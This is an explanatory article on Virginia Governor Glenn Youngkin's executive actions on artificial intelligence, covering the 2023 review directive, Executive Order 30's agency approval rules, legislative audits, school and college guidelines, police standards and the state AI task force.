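# Glenn Youngkin's Executive Orders on AI in Virginia's Government and Schools

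## The 2023 directive ordering a review of AI in state government

Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor of Virginia from January 2022 to January 2026, set the state's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through three executive actions. On 20 September 2023 he signed Executive Directive 5, which began a review of how the state should use AI. On 18 January 2024 he signed Executive Order 30, which set rules for state agencies and guidelines for education. On 11 July 2025 he announced Executive Order 51, under which officials used AI to look for state regulations to cut.

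Before entering politics, Youngkin spent 25 years at the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, which he left as co-chief executive in 2020. Virginia's constitution bars a governor from serving two terms in a row, so he had four years in office, and his successor would be free to undo anything he did by executive order alone. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him on 17 January 2026.

### What a governor can do by order

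A governor's order is an instruction to state executive branch employees. Under the Code of Virginia's *Chapter 1. Governor*, the governor makes and administers that branch's policies, "except as otherwise provided by the Constitution or law", and settles conflicts between agencies. He can require a report from any executive branch officer, at any time, on anything related to that officer's work. He appoints most agency heads and can dismiss them at will, and he can remove members of many state boards who refuse a lawful directive. These powers let him issue and enforce an order on AI without a vote in the legislature.

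A governor cannot amend a statute by order or spend money that the General Assembly, Virginia's legislature, has not appropriated. Outside emergencies, he has no general power to write rules for private companies. He also has less control over higher education, since he does not appoint the director of the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia (SCHEV), which coordinates the state's colleges.

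Executive orders and executive directives rest on the same authority but are numbered separately. The 2023 action was Executive Directive Number Five, the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two online libraries mistakenly file it as an executive order, one as Youngkin's *Executive Order Number Five* (2023) and the other as Youngkin's *Commonwealth of Virginia Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). Youngkin's Executive Order 5 is a different document. In the official list, the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Gubernatorial Documents*, Executive Order 27 is dated two days after the AI directive. Spanberger has since issued her own fifth order and fifth directive, and neither is about AI, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions*.

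### The two offices that did the work

Youngkin gave the review to the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM), working with the state's chief information officer. He had created ORM by executive order on 1 July 2022, as Schulte reported in *ORM, VITA to establish use standards, look for testing opportunities* (2023), and appointed Andrew Wheeler to run it. Wheeler had headed the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Trump, and the Virginia Senate had rejected him for a cabinet post in February 2022. ORM mainly oversaw and reduced state regulations. Youngkin did not explain in the directive why he chose ORM, though its existing work with every rule-writing agency made it a convenient choice.

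ORM kept the lead on AI for the rest of his term. A later director, Reeve Bull, signed the letter that opens the Virginia AI Task Force's *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026), which came out three days before Youngkin left office. On 30 June 2026 Spanberger rescinded the 2022 order that established ORM and, in the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), called ORM the "former" office. She did not rescind Directive 5 that day. By its terms, the directive remains in effect until a governor amends or withdraws it, although its tasks ended with its December 2023 deadline.

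Bob Osmond, the chief information officer in 2023, led the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which runs and oversees information technology (IT) for 65 executive branch agencies. The chief information officer's powers come from statute, which makes them harder to remove than ORM's. When Youngkin called for IT standards on AI, VITA already had a draft. The revision history of the Virginia Information Technologies Agency's *Enterprise Solutions Architecture [ESA] Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of mandatory requirements for agencies, begins on 4 August 2023, almost seven weeks before the directive. Staff revised the text on 21 August after comments from the consultancy Gartner, and again on 16 November after public comment.

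### Why Youngkin acted

Youngkin justified the directive by writing that federal and state policymakers were trying to understand AI and put guardrails around it, but "the pace is too slow". StateScoop quoted that complaint in its headline, *Virginia governor issues AI directive, warns government 'too slow' with policy*. He was objecting to a lack of rules, which is striking because he had created an office to cut them. He also applied the criticism to his own government, writing that Virginia "urgently needs standards and protocols" for bringing AI into state agencies.

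The charge was partly fair. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order on the subject was still almost six weeks away. But state legislatures had been busier than the phrase suggests. Schulte cited a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found that 14 states and Puerto Rico had adopted AI resolutions or laws in their 2023 sessions. Connecticut had already gone further than Youngkin's directive would, with a law requiring an inventory of the AI systems its agencies used and continuing assessments from February 2024. Youngkin's directive created no immediate guardrails but gave two offices 86 days to propose some.

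Youngkin's directive briefly named the dangers of AI: job displacement, "social and privacy intrusion", and possible harm to education. Further down, the tasks it assigned also covered cheating on schoolwork and growing demand for electricity. The benefits he expected were higher productivity, better-run government, new businesses and students ready for jobs that involve AI. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Directive on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2023), the announcement of the same day, added personalized education tools and better state customer service. Neither text contains the words "bias" or "discrimination", although the Office of Regulatory Management had to ensure that the government's use of AI was "impartial".

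Youngkin also argued that Virginia had a special duty to lead because of its universities, entrepreneurs, and the national security and military intelligence institutions headquartered there. His administration was to keep the state "competitive and innovative" while protecting its residents.

### What the review had to examine

The governor's office announced four areas of inquiry: legal protections, policy standards, IT safeguards, and the effects on schools and higher education. The directive was much broader, with four parts covering law and regulation, education and workforce development, the modernization of state government, and economic development. The announced areas correspond to a single list in the first part, where Youngkin asked ORM to recommend uniform standards for all state agencies.

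ORM had to work with the attorney general's office to review existing laws and regulations that might apply to AI, such as those on privacy and intellectual property, and decide whether any needed updating. It also had to recommend legal standards for agencies. Youngkin acknowledged that some of these might require legislation, which he could propose but not enact.

The policy standards were to set out when and how agencies could use AI. Youngkin suggested disclaimers, which tell residents that AI played a part in a service, and approval processes, which require agencies to get permission before they start using it. The Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) also had to write ethical guidelines and best practices for decisions made with AI, with attention to whether officials could explain and answer for what an algorithm produced.

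The directive has only a short line on IT safeguards, which mentions "systems standards". The announcement added cybersecurity and firewalls. VITA's draft shows more clearly what this meant in practice. By November 2023, it included a central registry of AI systems, approval by both VITA and the cabinet secretariat above the agency, and a requirement that agencies be able to switch off a system that behaved unexpectedly.

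The directive's education tasks included both restricting and expanding the use of AI. ORM had to work with the Department of Education, SCHEV and the colleges to promote guidelines for AI tools in learning and "prohibit cheating on schoolwork". They also had to consider using AI for personalized tutoring, especially from kindergarten through high school, and adding it to courses in technology, computer science and data analytics. Youngkin wanted partnerships with community colleges and industry associations to prepare students for work with AI, and a larger role for Virginia's colleges in AI research.

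Youngkin also directed ORM to identify areas for "piloting and testing" that would make government work better for Virginians, but the directive didn't set a budget or number of pilots, or name an agency to host one. ORM also had to evaluate how AI might change state employees' work and recommend how to support them through the change.

The economic tasks went well beyond government. With the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's business recruitment agency, ORM had to:

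- identify industries that might gain from AI, such as health care and transportation
- explore incubators, accelerators and other help for start-ups
- assess which kinds of jobs automation might eliminate and which it might create
- develop strategies to support the workers affected

The last item directed ORM to work with the Department of Energy to study how much more electricity the growth of computing would require. Virginia had more reason than most states to study this because, according to the Virginia AI Task Force, it has the largest concentration of data centers in the world.

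Youngkin's directive imposed no requirements on private companies, so developers did not have to register or test their AI systems or disclose anything about them. It mentions businesses as partners for schools and as start-ups to encourage. The review could still affect companies indirectly if it led to new legislation or to conditions on those that sell to the state. VITA's draft already included such conditions, because many of its requirements apply to "agencies and suppliers."

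### Other governors' orders that autumn

Youngkin was one of six governors who had announced AI orders since August 2023, according to the trade publication Government Technology. California's Gavin Newsom had signed a much more demanding one on 6 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) gave every agency under the governor 60 days to put a senior manager in charge of an inventory of its high-risk uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Further deadlines ran to January 2025 and covered purchasing guidelines, secure test environments, staff training and revised contract terms. Newsom named bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination among the risks. Youngkin's order set one deadline and did not require agencies to list or stop using the AI they already had.

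Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's order on generative AI created a standing board to oversee its use, and his office planned the board's first meeting for the following week. Virginia had no comparable body until Youngkin appointed an expert task force in 2024.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group in Washington, compared eight states' actions in its *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its analysts judged Virginia's broader than most, because it covered all AI and not only generative AI, but "less strict", like those of Oregon and Wisconsin. The second judgment is a little harsh, because by the group's own account the governors of Oregon and Wisconsin only created task forces to study and advise, whereas Youngkin gave a long list of tasks and a short deadline to officials who could write standards themselves.

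Youngkin's interest in the extra electricity that AI would need also set his directive apart from Newsom's order in California. StateScoop reported that California, like Virginia, was studying that need, but Newsom's order includes no such study. Its energy section is about threats that generative AI might pose to power infrastructure.

### What ORM delivered

The deadline was 15 December 2023, the date given in the Commonwealth of Virginia's text and reported by Schulte and StateScoop. *Virginia Governor Issues Executive Directive Number Five* (2023), Werner's article for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, incorrectly gives the date as 1 December.

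ORM's recommendations reached Youngkin on Thursday 14 December, a day early, Wheeler told reporters for VPM News's *General Assembly, Youngkin's admin are already working on AI policy* (2023). They were not yet public. Wheeler said the governor "had some questions" and staff would adjust some of the documents before releasing them. He gave only an outline of the contents, which covered data protection, the power needs of data centers, workforce recommendations, how to tell Virginians when AI had played a part in a state service, and how to prepare pupils to use AI "thoughtfully and responsibly". The directive contained no specific instructions on policing, which Wheeler said would get a separate process and probably its own standards. He also said the state would look for bias in the software it bought.

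Meanwhile, legislators were drafting AI bills without having seen ORM's drafts. Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate and a founder of the legislature's technology caucus, told VPM News that she wanted "some transparency" but also accurate material. She did not press the point.

Part of the work came out five weeks later, when Youngkin signed Executive Order 30. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) links to the finished policy and IT standards and to the education guidelines. It does not link to a review of existing law, or to the analysis Youngkin had ordered on the labor market and electricity demand. The December recommendations do not seem to have been published separately.

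## Executive Order 30 and the approval of AI in state agencies

When Youngkin signed Executive Order 30 on 18 January 2024, the standards that ORM and VITA had prepared during the 2023 review became binding on state agencies. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's oversight agency, later listed who had to do what under the order in JLARC's *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025):

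- ORM was responsible for the AI policy standards.
- VITA had to establish IT security standards and a process for approving agencies' uses of AI.
- The Secretary of Education was responsible for guidelines on AI in schools and colleges.
- The Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security had to produce standards for law enforcement and, with the health secretary, examine how to protect children from online predators.
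- ORM had to set up an expert task force to advise on the standards and on pilots.

Like the directive, the order could still affect companies that dealt with the state. *Overview of Virginia's AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide, warned suppliers and contractors of this.

Youngkin also announced $600,000 for pilots to test the standards. The Office of the Governor of Virginia described this as "proposed" money from his budget plan, which the General Assembly still had to approve. It is unclear whether legislators appropriated the money or what it paid for. Osmond, still the chief information officer, described several AI projects to JLARC in November 2025 without tying any to the $600,000, and JLARC's briefing does not mention the sum. Some pilots did take place, as VITA's *Commonwealth AI Strategy Report published by AI Task Force* (2026) mentions the agency's "proofs of concept, and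 pilot applications".

### The IT standards

For its IT standards, Youngkin's order put into force VITA's existing *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* (2023). According to VITA's web page of the same title, the requirements apply to existing and new uses of AI, whether embedded in other software or stand-alone.

The Office of Data Governance and Analytics, which became part of VITA in 2025, combined the IT and policy standards in a form for agencies, the Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The form is undated, but its section numbers match the 2024 policy. Among the IT rules it lists:

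- A person must review each AI decision before anyone acts on it, if the agency classes the process as mission essential or business critical.
- Agencies may use facial recognition only to confirm someone's identity, not to monitor or track people.
- Systems must log the path to each decision so that staff can trace it.
- Agencies must certify each system's trustworthiness every year, using criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

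Agencies received their formal introduction to the order at an information session on 22 May, four months after it was issued. *Executive Order 30 and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Heslinga, Smith and Cherkis, 2024), presented there, covered registration, oversight and approval by cabinet secretaries.

### The approval process, step by step

The earliest text of VITA's *Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is from 17 January 2024, the day before Youngkin signed the order, although VITA now gives 26 May 2024 as the date of the original. A copy marked "Revision 3" is from 27 June 2024. It is nearly identical to the January text but adds a list of exemptions. The rules below therefore date from January 2024 unless another date appears.

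An agency first had to identify a benefit to the public, such as shorter waits or lower costs for people dealing with the state. It then had to compare AI with other technology and with changes to its procedures, and determine that AI was "the optimal solution". The comparison had to include a regulatory impact analysis, the kind of cost-benefit study agencies prepare for new regulations.

Next came an entry in VITA's AI registry, stating what the system was for and whether it would recommend decisions or make them. This applied to internal systems, which only help an office run, and to external ones, which analyze data about individual people or businesses, make decisions about them or produce output they can see. The proposal then went through four stages of review:

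1. The agency's IT representative and information security officer approved it.
2. VITA and the chief information officer reviewed it.
3. The cabinet secretary responsible for the agency approved or rejected it.
4. The Secretary of Administration, consulting the governor's chief counsel, reviewed the ethical issues.

The last stage, review by the Secretary of Administration, may have been optional in practice. The state's assessment form marks it "as needed", and the process chart in Osmond (2025), in *Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission Brief*, ends with the agency's own secretary.

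The approval criteria first required managers to verify that a system would not unlawfully discriminate, or have an unlawful disparate impact, based on characteristics such as race, age, disability or lawful source of income. Youngkin's 2023 directive did not contain the word "discrimination". Managers also had to consider human oversight, risks to privacy, security and safety, the handling of state data, costs, and any warranties from the developer. If a vendor had tested its product for bias or security flaws, the agency had to review the results.

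Agencies had to put a disclaimer on AI decisions and outputs, with different wording depending on whether AI generated them or only assisted. For decisions about members of the public, agencies also had to explain how they used AI, how much people reviewed the results, and how to appeal if an appeal was available. The data rules limited AI systems to the personal data they needed and allowed sensitive data only in private systems restricted to state users.

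The June 2024 exemptions cover AI that defends the state's computer systems, AI embedded in "common commercial products", and research and teaching at public colleges. In 2025, JLARC described another exemption for internal uses that involve no personal data and are still in development.

### What changed in June 2026

VITA revised the policy on 30 June 2026, five months into Spanberger's term. The revised *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026) keeps the basic process and the three exemptions but changes several related rules.

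| Subject | 2024 policy | Revision of 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AI | Agencies "should" examine them | Agencies "must" examine them |
| Final approval | The agency's own cabinet secretary, with a separate ethics review by the Secretary of Administration | The Secretary of Administration; the agency's secretariat only receives notices |
| Public notice | Disclaimers on decisions and outputs | Also notice before AI makes a decision about someone, and notice to job applicants and employees |
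| Outside products | Disclaimers should describe the data sets, their cutoff dates, known biases and warranties | No equivalent requirement |
| Personal data | General limits on collection, storage and access | Also annual audits of high-risk systems and extra protection for groups such as children and people on public benefits |
| Vendors | Agencies vet them | Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial AI on residents' personal information |
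| Agency records | An entry in the registry | Entries must be complete and current, and agencies must track use, cost and performance |

Most of these changes make the policy stricter. The main loss is the information about outside products, which would have given residents some idea of the data and biases behind a vendor's system.

The revised policy rests on the chief information officer's powers under state law and does not cite Executive Order 30. The approval rules that the order put into force remain in place, although VITA's web page now marks the order "RESCINDED" without giving a date or naming the document that withdrew it.

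### A hypothetical benefits tool

Suppose a state agency wants software that scores benefit applications for likely eligibility and recommends approval or denial. This example is hypothetical, but JLARC staff suggested in October 2026 that AI could help reduce errors in the federal food-aid program that Virginia administers.

Under the June 2026 policy, this would be an external system because it analyzes data about individuals. The agency could cite faster decisions as the public benefit, but would have to compare the tool with alternatives such as a simpler application form or software that applies fixed rules. The tool's registry entry would state that it makes recommendations. Reviewers would need to know whether the tool wrongly recommended denial more often for some groups, such as disabled applicants.

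If a caseworker made the final decision, the letter to the applicant would need the disclaimer that it was "created with assistance from artificial intelligence". It should also explain the caseworker's role and any right to appeal. Because the tool handles data about people receiving benefits, the agency would have to add human oversight, tighter security and regular bias audits. Under the state's assessment form, the tool would probably be high risk, a category for systems that make or "heavily influence" decisions about people's rights or benefits. A score about a person also counts as personal information under the form, so the agency would need procedures for applicants to see and challenge it.

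The Virginia Racing Commission's use of AI to transcribe hearings, which VITA approved, is much simpler because the tool does not recommend an outcome. Errors could matter if someone relied on the transcript in a dispute, but staff can check it against a recording if they keep one. Unless an exemption applied, the 2024 policy still required the same impact analysis and chain of approvals for this tool as for software that helps decide whether a family receives benefits.

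### The ban on "black box" systems

The benefits tool would also have to comply with a rule that, since January 2024, has barred agencies from using unexplainable, or "black box", AI in any decision-making or approval process. The 2026 revision defines such AI as systems "whose decision logic cannot be explained", but it does not define an adequate explanation.

This test is hard for language models, the technology behind most current chatbots, to pass. A language model computes its answers using billions of numerical values learned in training, and it usually contains no written rule, such as an income limit, that a caseworker could look up. Researchers can trace some of this computation, but not reliably enough to give an applicant the full reason for a decision. When asked to explain its answer, a model produces a plausible account that may not match how it reached that answer.

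On a strict reading, agencies could not use a language model to score benefit claims, even if a person approved the result. They could use software with fixed rules, or a simple points system in which staff can follow each step. Transcription and translation tools would usually be allowed because they are not used to make decisions.

A looser reading would require an explanation of the decision, but not of every calculation in the model. For example, a language model could find the income figure on a payslip and show the caseworker where it appeared. The caseworker would check the figure, apply the published eligibility rules and give the reasons for the decision. This reading is more workable and fits the policy's separate disclaimer for AI-assisted decisions, but it protects applicants only if caseworkers have the time and confidence to disagree with the software.

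The assessment form gives agencies even more discretion. They can describe a system as explainable, "partially explainable" or a black box, and only the last answer triggers the ban. The form does not define "partially explainable" or attach any consequence to it, so an agency could describe almost any language model that way.

Some state projects already come close to this limit. Osmond told JLARC that the state's Medicaid agency was using AI in processing claims, and that the Department of Environmental Quality was working on water permits with agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A permit is an approval, so the ban could apply directly. That depends largely on whether the software would assess applications or only organize the paperwork, which is not clear from Osmond's slides.

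### JLARC's first review, November 2025

JLARC reviewed how the process was working in a briefing to legislators on 10 November 2025. As of 31 October, the registry held over 180 proposed and approved use cases, and VITA had approved over 90. A use case is one use of AI in a project, so a single project may have several. VITA put the number of approvals at 112 by the time of the briefing.

These figures probably undercount AI in state government. JLARC found that agencies' entries were often out of date, that some agencies did not know which uses to include, and that some had not reported their uses at all. The agencies that had not reported were bypassing the approval process, and JLARC could not tell whether their systems met the standards. However, JLARC based these findings on a small number of interviews and cautioned that it did not know how widespread the unreported uses were.

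Agencies also complained about having to register projects through several poorly coordinated computer systems, and they wanted clearer guidance and more chances to learn from one another. Different teams at VITA could give different answers to the same question. Kimberly Sarte, a JLARC associate director, said VITA lacked "one singular voice around AI", according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows*.

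Virginia was not unusually far behind. JLARC cited a 2024 survey in which 61% of states had an AI registry and 67% had policies on responsible use and security. Georgia and Texas, which run their IT in a similar way to Virginia, were going further by centralizing oversight and building secure places to test AI.

Osmond did not directly address the agencies' frustrations at the meeting, Virginia Mercury reported. He called the registry a key part of VITA's oversight and pointed to the growing number of approvals, saying "we've come a long way". That was a fair description of the increase, but more approvals do not show that agencies are reporting everything or that the reviews are good. According to JLARC, VITA was forming a team to give more consistent advice, simplifying the registry and clarifying what agencies had to enter. By October 2026 it had published instructions for a new registry.

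### JLARC's second review, October 2026

Legislators on the commission wanted a broader study. In a resolution of 16 December, *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (JLARC, 2025), they asked staff to examine how agencies used AI, whether employees had the skills to use it, and whether state policies allowed innovation while limiting risks. Staff also had to review other states' laws and propose options for long-term oversight.

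JLARC presented the results on 13 October 2026. Mirshahi (2026) reported in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk. Palmer (2026) wrote in *JLARC report* that the state needed risk-based criteria and timely updates. Dickens (2026) reported in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* that the study also called for more expertise to oversee agencies and draft AI laws. Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia told Dickens they expected the legislature to act in its 2027 session.

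In addition to the criticism about controlling AI, Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reported that state government was "falling short" in preparing to take advantage of it. Slow or confusing approvals can delay useful tools and still do little to stop harmful ones that nobody has registered.

The finding about risk needs some qualification, because the state's assessment form sorts systems into low, medium and high risk and describes each level. But the form requires approval from VITA and the agency's cabinet secretariat at every level. The June 2026 policy requires annual audits of "high-risk" systems without defining the term, so an agency that read only the policy would not know which of its systems to audit.

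### Problems in the rules and in their use

Some of these problems come from the rules Youngkin's order put into force. The rules put simple and consequential uses through much the same process, left "black box" open to interpretation and relied on agencies to self-report. They did not require VITA to publish the registry, although the policy's introduction calls for better public understanding of how the state uses AI. California's 2023 order, by contrast, started with an inventory of high-risk uses.

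Other problems came from how officials carried out the rules. VITA ran the registry across poorly coordinated systems and gave agencies conflicting advice, neither of which the policy required. Agencies that knew about the registry but left their projects out were also at fault. VITA can fix much of this without a new order, and its new registry may help, but better software alone will not settle which AI uses deserve the closest scrutiny.

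### The DeepSeek ban

In February 2025, Youngkin issued Executive Order 46, which banned the use of AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on state government technology. The ban applied to every agency, whatever the purpose, whereas under Executive Order 30 an agency could propose a tool and argue that its benefits justified the risks. VITA marks Executive Order 30 as rescinded but still lists the DeepSeek ban among its AI guidance without that label.

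## Executive Order 30 in schools and policing, and its expert task force

The approval rules in Executive Order 30 applied to state agencies, but most of Virginia's teachers work for local school boards, which the governor does not control. The order therefore relied mostly on advice for education, in a short state document, *Guidelines for AI Integration Throughout Education in the Commonwealth of Virginia*. The guidelines came out with the order in January 2024 and cover kindergarten through university.

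### The education guidelines

The guidelines contain six principles. The strictest, "do no harm," requires schools and colleges to follow the order's policy and IT standards, protect personal information and avoid algorithms whose biases lead to discrimination. They may use AI only where it could improve on current practice. The other principles call for integrity, human judgment, experimentation, partnerships with employers and researchers, and frequent revision as AI changes.

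AI "should never fully replace teachers", because students need wisdom, feedback and empathy from a person. It also should not override a student's own thinking. School leaders should give teachers time to try AI tools themselves, so they can judge the risks and uses from experience.

Youngkin's 2023 directive called for a ban on cheating, but the 2024 text does not ban AI in assignments or mention software for detecting it. It calls on schools to teach ethics, enforce an honor code "with real consequences", design assignments that require original thought, and tell students when and how they may use generative AI. This leaves much of the decision about AI use to individual teachers. That is probably unavoidable, because a use of AI that is cheating in an essay may be the purpose of an exercise in a programming course.

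The guidelines have less detail on privacy. Schools should set clear rules on data, but the guidelines do not specify what student information a teacher may enter into a chatbot. Preparing students for work is one of the main aims, but the guidelines require no new course. Schools are to fit lessons on responsible use of technology into existing subjects, from mathematics to health, and learn from employers which skills students will need.

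The word "shall" appears only in the tasks for state bodies. The Department of Education and SCHEV, the higher education council, had to:

- meet monthly with the Secretary of Education's team
- keep advice on generative AI up to date, including best practices for local policies
- create rules and levels of approval for AI tools
- prepare training for boards, educators, families and students
- collect and share examples of successful use
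- adjust their staffing so they could advise schools and colleges on AI tools
- design short training credentials with the community college system

Apart from the monthly meetings, these tasks had no schedule, and the two bodies did not have to report publicly on their progress.

School boards and college boards received a list of "roles and responsibilities", such as writing an acceptable use policy and clarifying what students may do with AI in assignments. Faculty and staff were to enforce the policy and discuss it with students and parents. The list has no dates or penalties. The "do no harm" principle uses the word "must", but VITA's approval policy exempts research and teaching at public colleges.

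The Virginia AI Task Force later called the guidelines "nation-leading". They were early, but ExcelinEd (2024), an education policy group, counted 14 states with AI guidance for schools by August 2024. Virginia's text cited Oregon's guides as models for state agencies.

### What schools did with them

The largest training effort the task force reported was a "Generative AI Year of Learning", which the state association of school superintendents ran with the Department of Education and a consulting firm. It supported 75 of Virginia's 131 school divisions (the state's term for districts), with four in-person sessions for each regional group. The department also issued model policies on acceptable use, data privacy and internet safety.

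Local rules spread more slowly. In *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed what 50 school divisions, the 15 largest and 35 chosen at random, had posted publicly by June 2026. Nineteen had a formal AI policy, two were developing one, and 29 had none that the researchers could identify. More divisions (27) had published guidelines, which recommend practices but lack the force of a board-adopted rule.

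Only two of the 23 rural divisions in the sample had a policy, compared with 17 of the other 27. Because the sample includes all the largest divisions, the statewide gap is probably wider. The researchers found training in only eight of the 19 divisions with a policy and three of the 29 without one. These figures are consistent with the task force's count of 75, which covers school systems that received outside support rather than those that publicly offered training to their own teachers. The review may also have missed some AI documents because some divisions keep them behind staff logins.

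Lee and colleagues found that many local documents echoed the state guidelines, including "do no harm". The most consistent local message was that AI should support educators and not replace them, although divisions could have taken that idea from many sources. Most divisions took the same approach to cheating as the state, distinguishing honest from dishonest use without banning AI. Gloucester County, for example, does not let students submit AI-generated content as original work.

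The guidelines therefore seem to have influenced how divisions worded their local rules more than whether they adopted any. Lee and colleagues described such state guidance as "directional rather than binding" and thought its effect depended heavily on each division's capacity to act on it.

In 2026 legislators made local AI policies compulsory. State Senator Stella Pekarsky, a Democrat, told VPM News, in a story carried by WHRO (2026), that schools needed "some statewide guidance" for writing their policies. Virginia had already had statewide guidelines for two years, but she evidently did not think they were enough. Delegate Sam Rasoul, also a Democrat, had proposed that school districts bar teachers from requiring students to use chatbots, but the final compromise was closer to Pekarsky's bill.

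The resulting laws took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm Williams Mullen, the Department of Education must study how schools use AI and issue new guidance, and local boards must adopt and enforce policies consistent with it. The laws also create a pilot program for AI in education.

### JLARC's study of college policies

SCHEV supported a summit on AI in education at George Mason University, and two professors there wrote up the results in *Reference Guide for AI Integration in Education in the Commonwealth of Virginia* (Shehu and Seshaiyer, 2025). The guide offers colleges a roadmap for adopting AI. SCHEV released it in support of Executive Order 30 but noted that it did not represent the council's own positions, so it was not a state model policy.

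Colleges were also making their own rules. The University of Virginia had an AI task force in 2023, before Youngkin's order. The university leaves many decisions to instructors, who must state in each syllabus which uses they allow, according to All Virginia News' *JLARC Ordered to Study AI Policies Across Virginia's Colleges and Universities* (2026). James Madison University set up a task force to establish "campus-wide expectations", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Virginia colleges race to build AI-ready campuses* (2026).

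In early 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Joint Resolution No. 32* (2026) ordered JLARC to survey colleges' policies and evaluate how each deals with academic integrity, data privacy, equity and access, transparency, and faculty autonomy. JLARC must also write a model policy and recommend tools and courses for a statewide clearinghouse. Its summary is due by the start of the 2028 session. Delegate Amy Laufer, a Democrat, sponsored the study, and the House approved it 97 to 0, according to VPAP's *HJ32* (2026). By October 2026 the work had not fully begun.

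The resolution cites Executive Order 30, and its first clause repeats the opening sentence of the education guidelines almost word for word, so its drafters clearly knew of the guidelines. But the tasks it gives JLARC are close to those the guidelines had given SCHEV two years earlier, which was supposed to provide best practices for policies and serve as a "resource bank". Legislators would have had less reason to ask for a model policy and a clearinghouse if colleges already had good versions of both. The resolution shows that nobody had given legislators a full account of colleges' policies, but it does not show that colleges lacked them.

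Access to AI may be the hardest of JLARC's topics for colleges to address on their own. Andy Pennock, a public policy professor who co-chaired the University of Virginia's 2023 task force, worried that large universities could afford advanced AI tools that community colleges could not. The 2024 guidelines called for "access for all learners" but did not specify who would pay for it.

### Standards for police

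Youngkin's order gave Public Safety Secretary Terry Cole and Attorney General Jason Miyares nine months, until 18 October 2024, to write AI standards for all state law enforcement agencies. Cole also had to provide standards to local police departments that asked for them. In June 2025, VPM News' *Youngkin administration has missed deadline to set AI rules for state police* (2025) found that the rules were still not in place. A spokesperson for Youngkin said the administration was working with its task force and others to finalize them, but did not explain the delay.

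The administration eventually published the undated Commonwealth of Virginia's *Model Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Law Enforcement*. The task force linked to it in January 2026, so it came out between seven and fifteen months late. Its six guidelines ask police agencies to:

- obey all federal, state and local laws, and check AI products against them before use
- have a person review every result an AI system produces
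- use AI to make officers safer, for example by sharing data across jurisdictions
- use AI to make police work more effective, for example by drafting incident reports
- adopt procedures for approving and deploying AI
- review their uses of AI periodically and train staff

These are weaker than the standards Youngkin had ordered. Two of the six encourage police to use more AI, and the instruction to obey the law adds nothing. State agencies must still comply with Executive Order 30, while local departments "should consider" adopting similar procedures. The rule on human review is firm but narrow. The reviewer has to check that a result follows the agency's policies, but not that it is correct.

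The guidelines do not mention facial recognition, license plate readers or racial bias. Steven Keener, a criminologist at Christopher Newport University, had told VPM News that algorithms trained on biased data could reproduce past discrimination, and asked how long private companies kept the data they collected for police. A state law places some limits on police use of facial recognition, and state agencies had to follow the order's rules against discrimination, but local police got no specific advice on Keener's concerns.

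The document is more useful as a description of how police were already using AI. In June 2025 the Virginia State Police had declined to tell VPM News how it used AI. The guidelines list two registered uses, legal research and software testing, and show that the agency was evaluating "predictive analytics for crime prevention". Keener's warning applies to that technology, since predictions based on past police records can repeat any bias in them. The Department of Corrections was using AI to find investigative leads in large amounts of data, and police in Lynchburg were using it to transcribe recordings and draft routine emails.

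### The review of child safety

Youngkin also ordered a review of whether existing safeguards were enough to protect children from online predators who use AI, according to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state lawmakers. His administration does not seem to have published the result. The task force's final report discusses child safety several times but cites no finished review. Two years after the order, the task force wrote only that Virginia was "actively exploring" ways to keep children safe.

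### The 2024 AI Task Force

Youngkin named ten volunteers to the expert task force on 16 October 2024, nine months after he ordered its creation and two days before the police standards were due. Government Technology's *Virginia Activates Its Artificial Intelligence Task Force* noted that more members might be added. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force* lists eleven members, and the final report lists twelve.

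The task force could only advise. Its members were to comment on the order's standards, state agencies' uses of AI, pilots and possible legislation, and to hold at least two public meetings a year. The agenda for their first meeting, on 9 December 2024, listed a discussion of "How Virginia Can Win in the AI Space" before one on guardrails (Virginia Office of Regulatory Management [ORM], 2024). Reeve Bull, ORM's director, later wrote that the members met several times in 2024 and 2025.

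In *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), the governor's office said it had drawn the members from educational institutions, nonprofits and private corporations. They were well qualified to discuss education and technology policy, and included a dean at Hampton University, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, the head of an international association for technology in education, and an executive from a nonprofit that works on education data. Three worked at the Foundation for American Innovation or the Institute for Progress, think tanks that promote technological progress. Bill Cleveland, a former vice mayor of Alexandria, had also been a Capitol Police officer.

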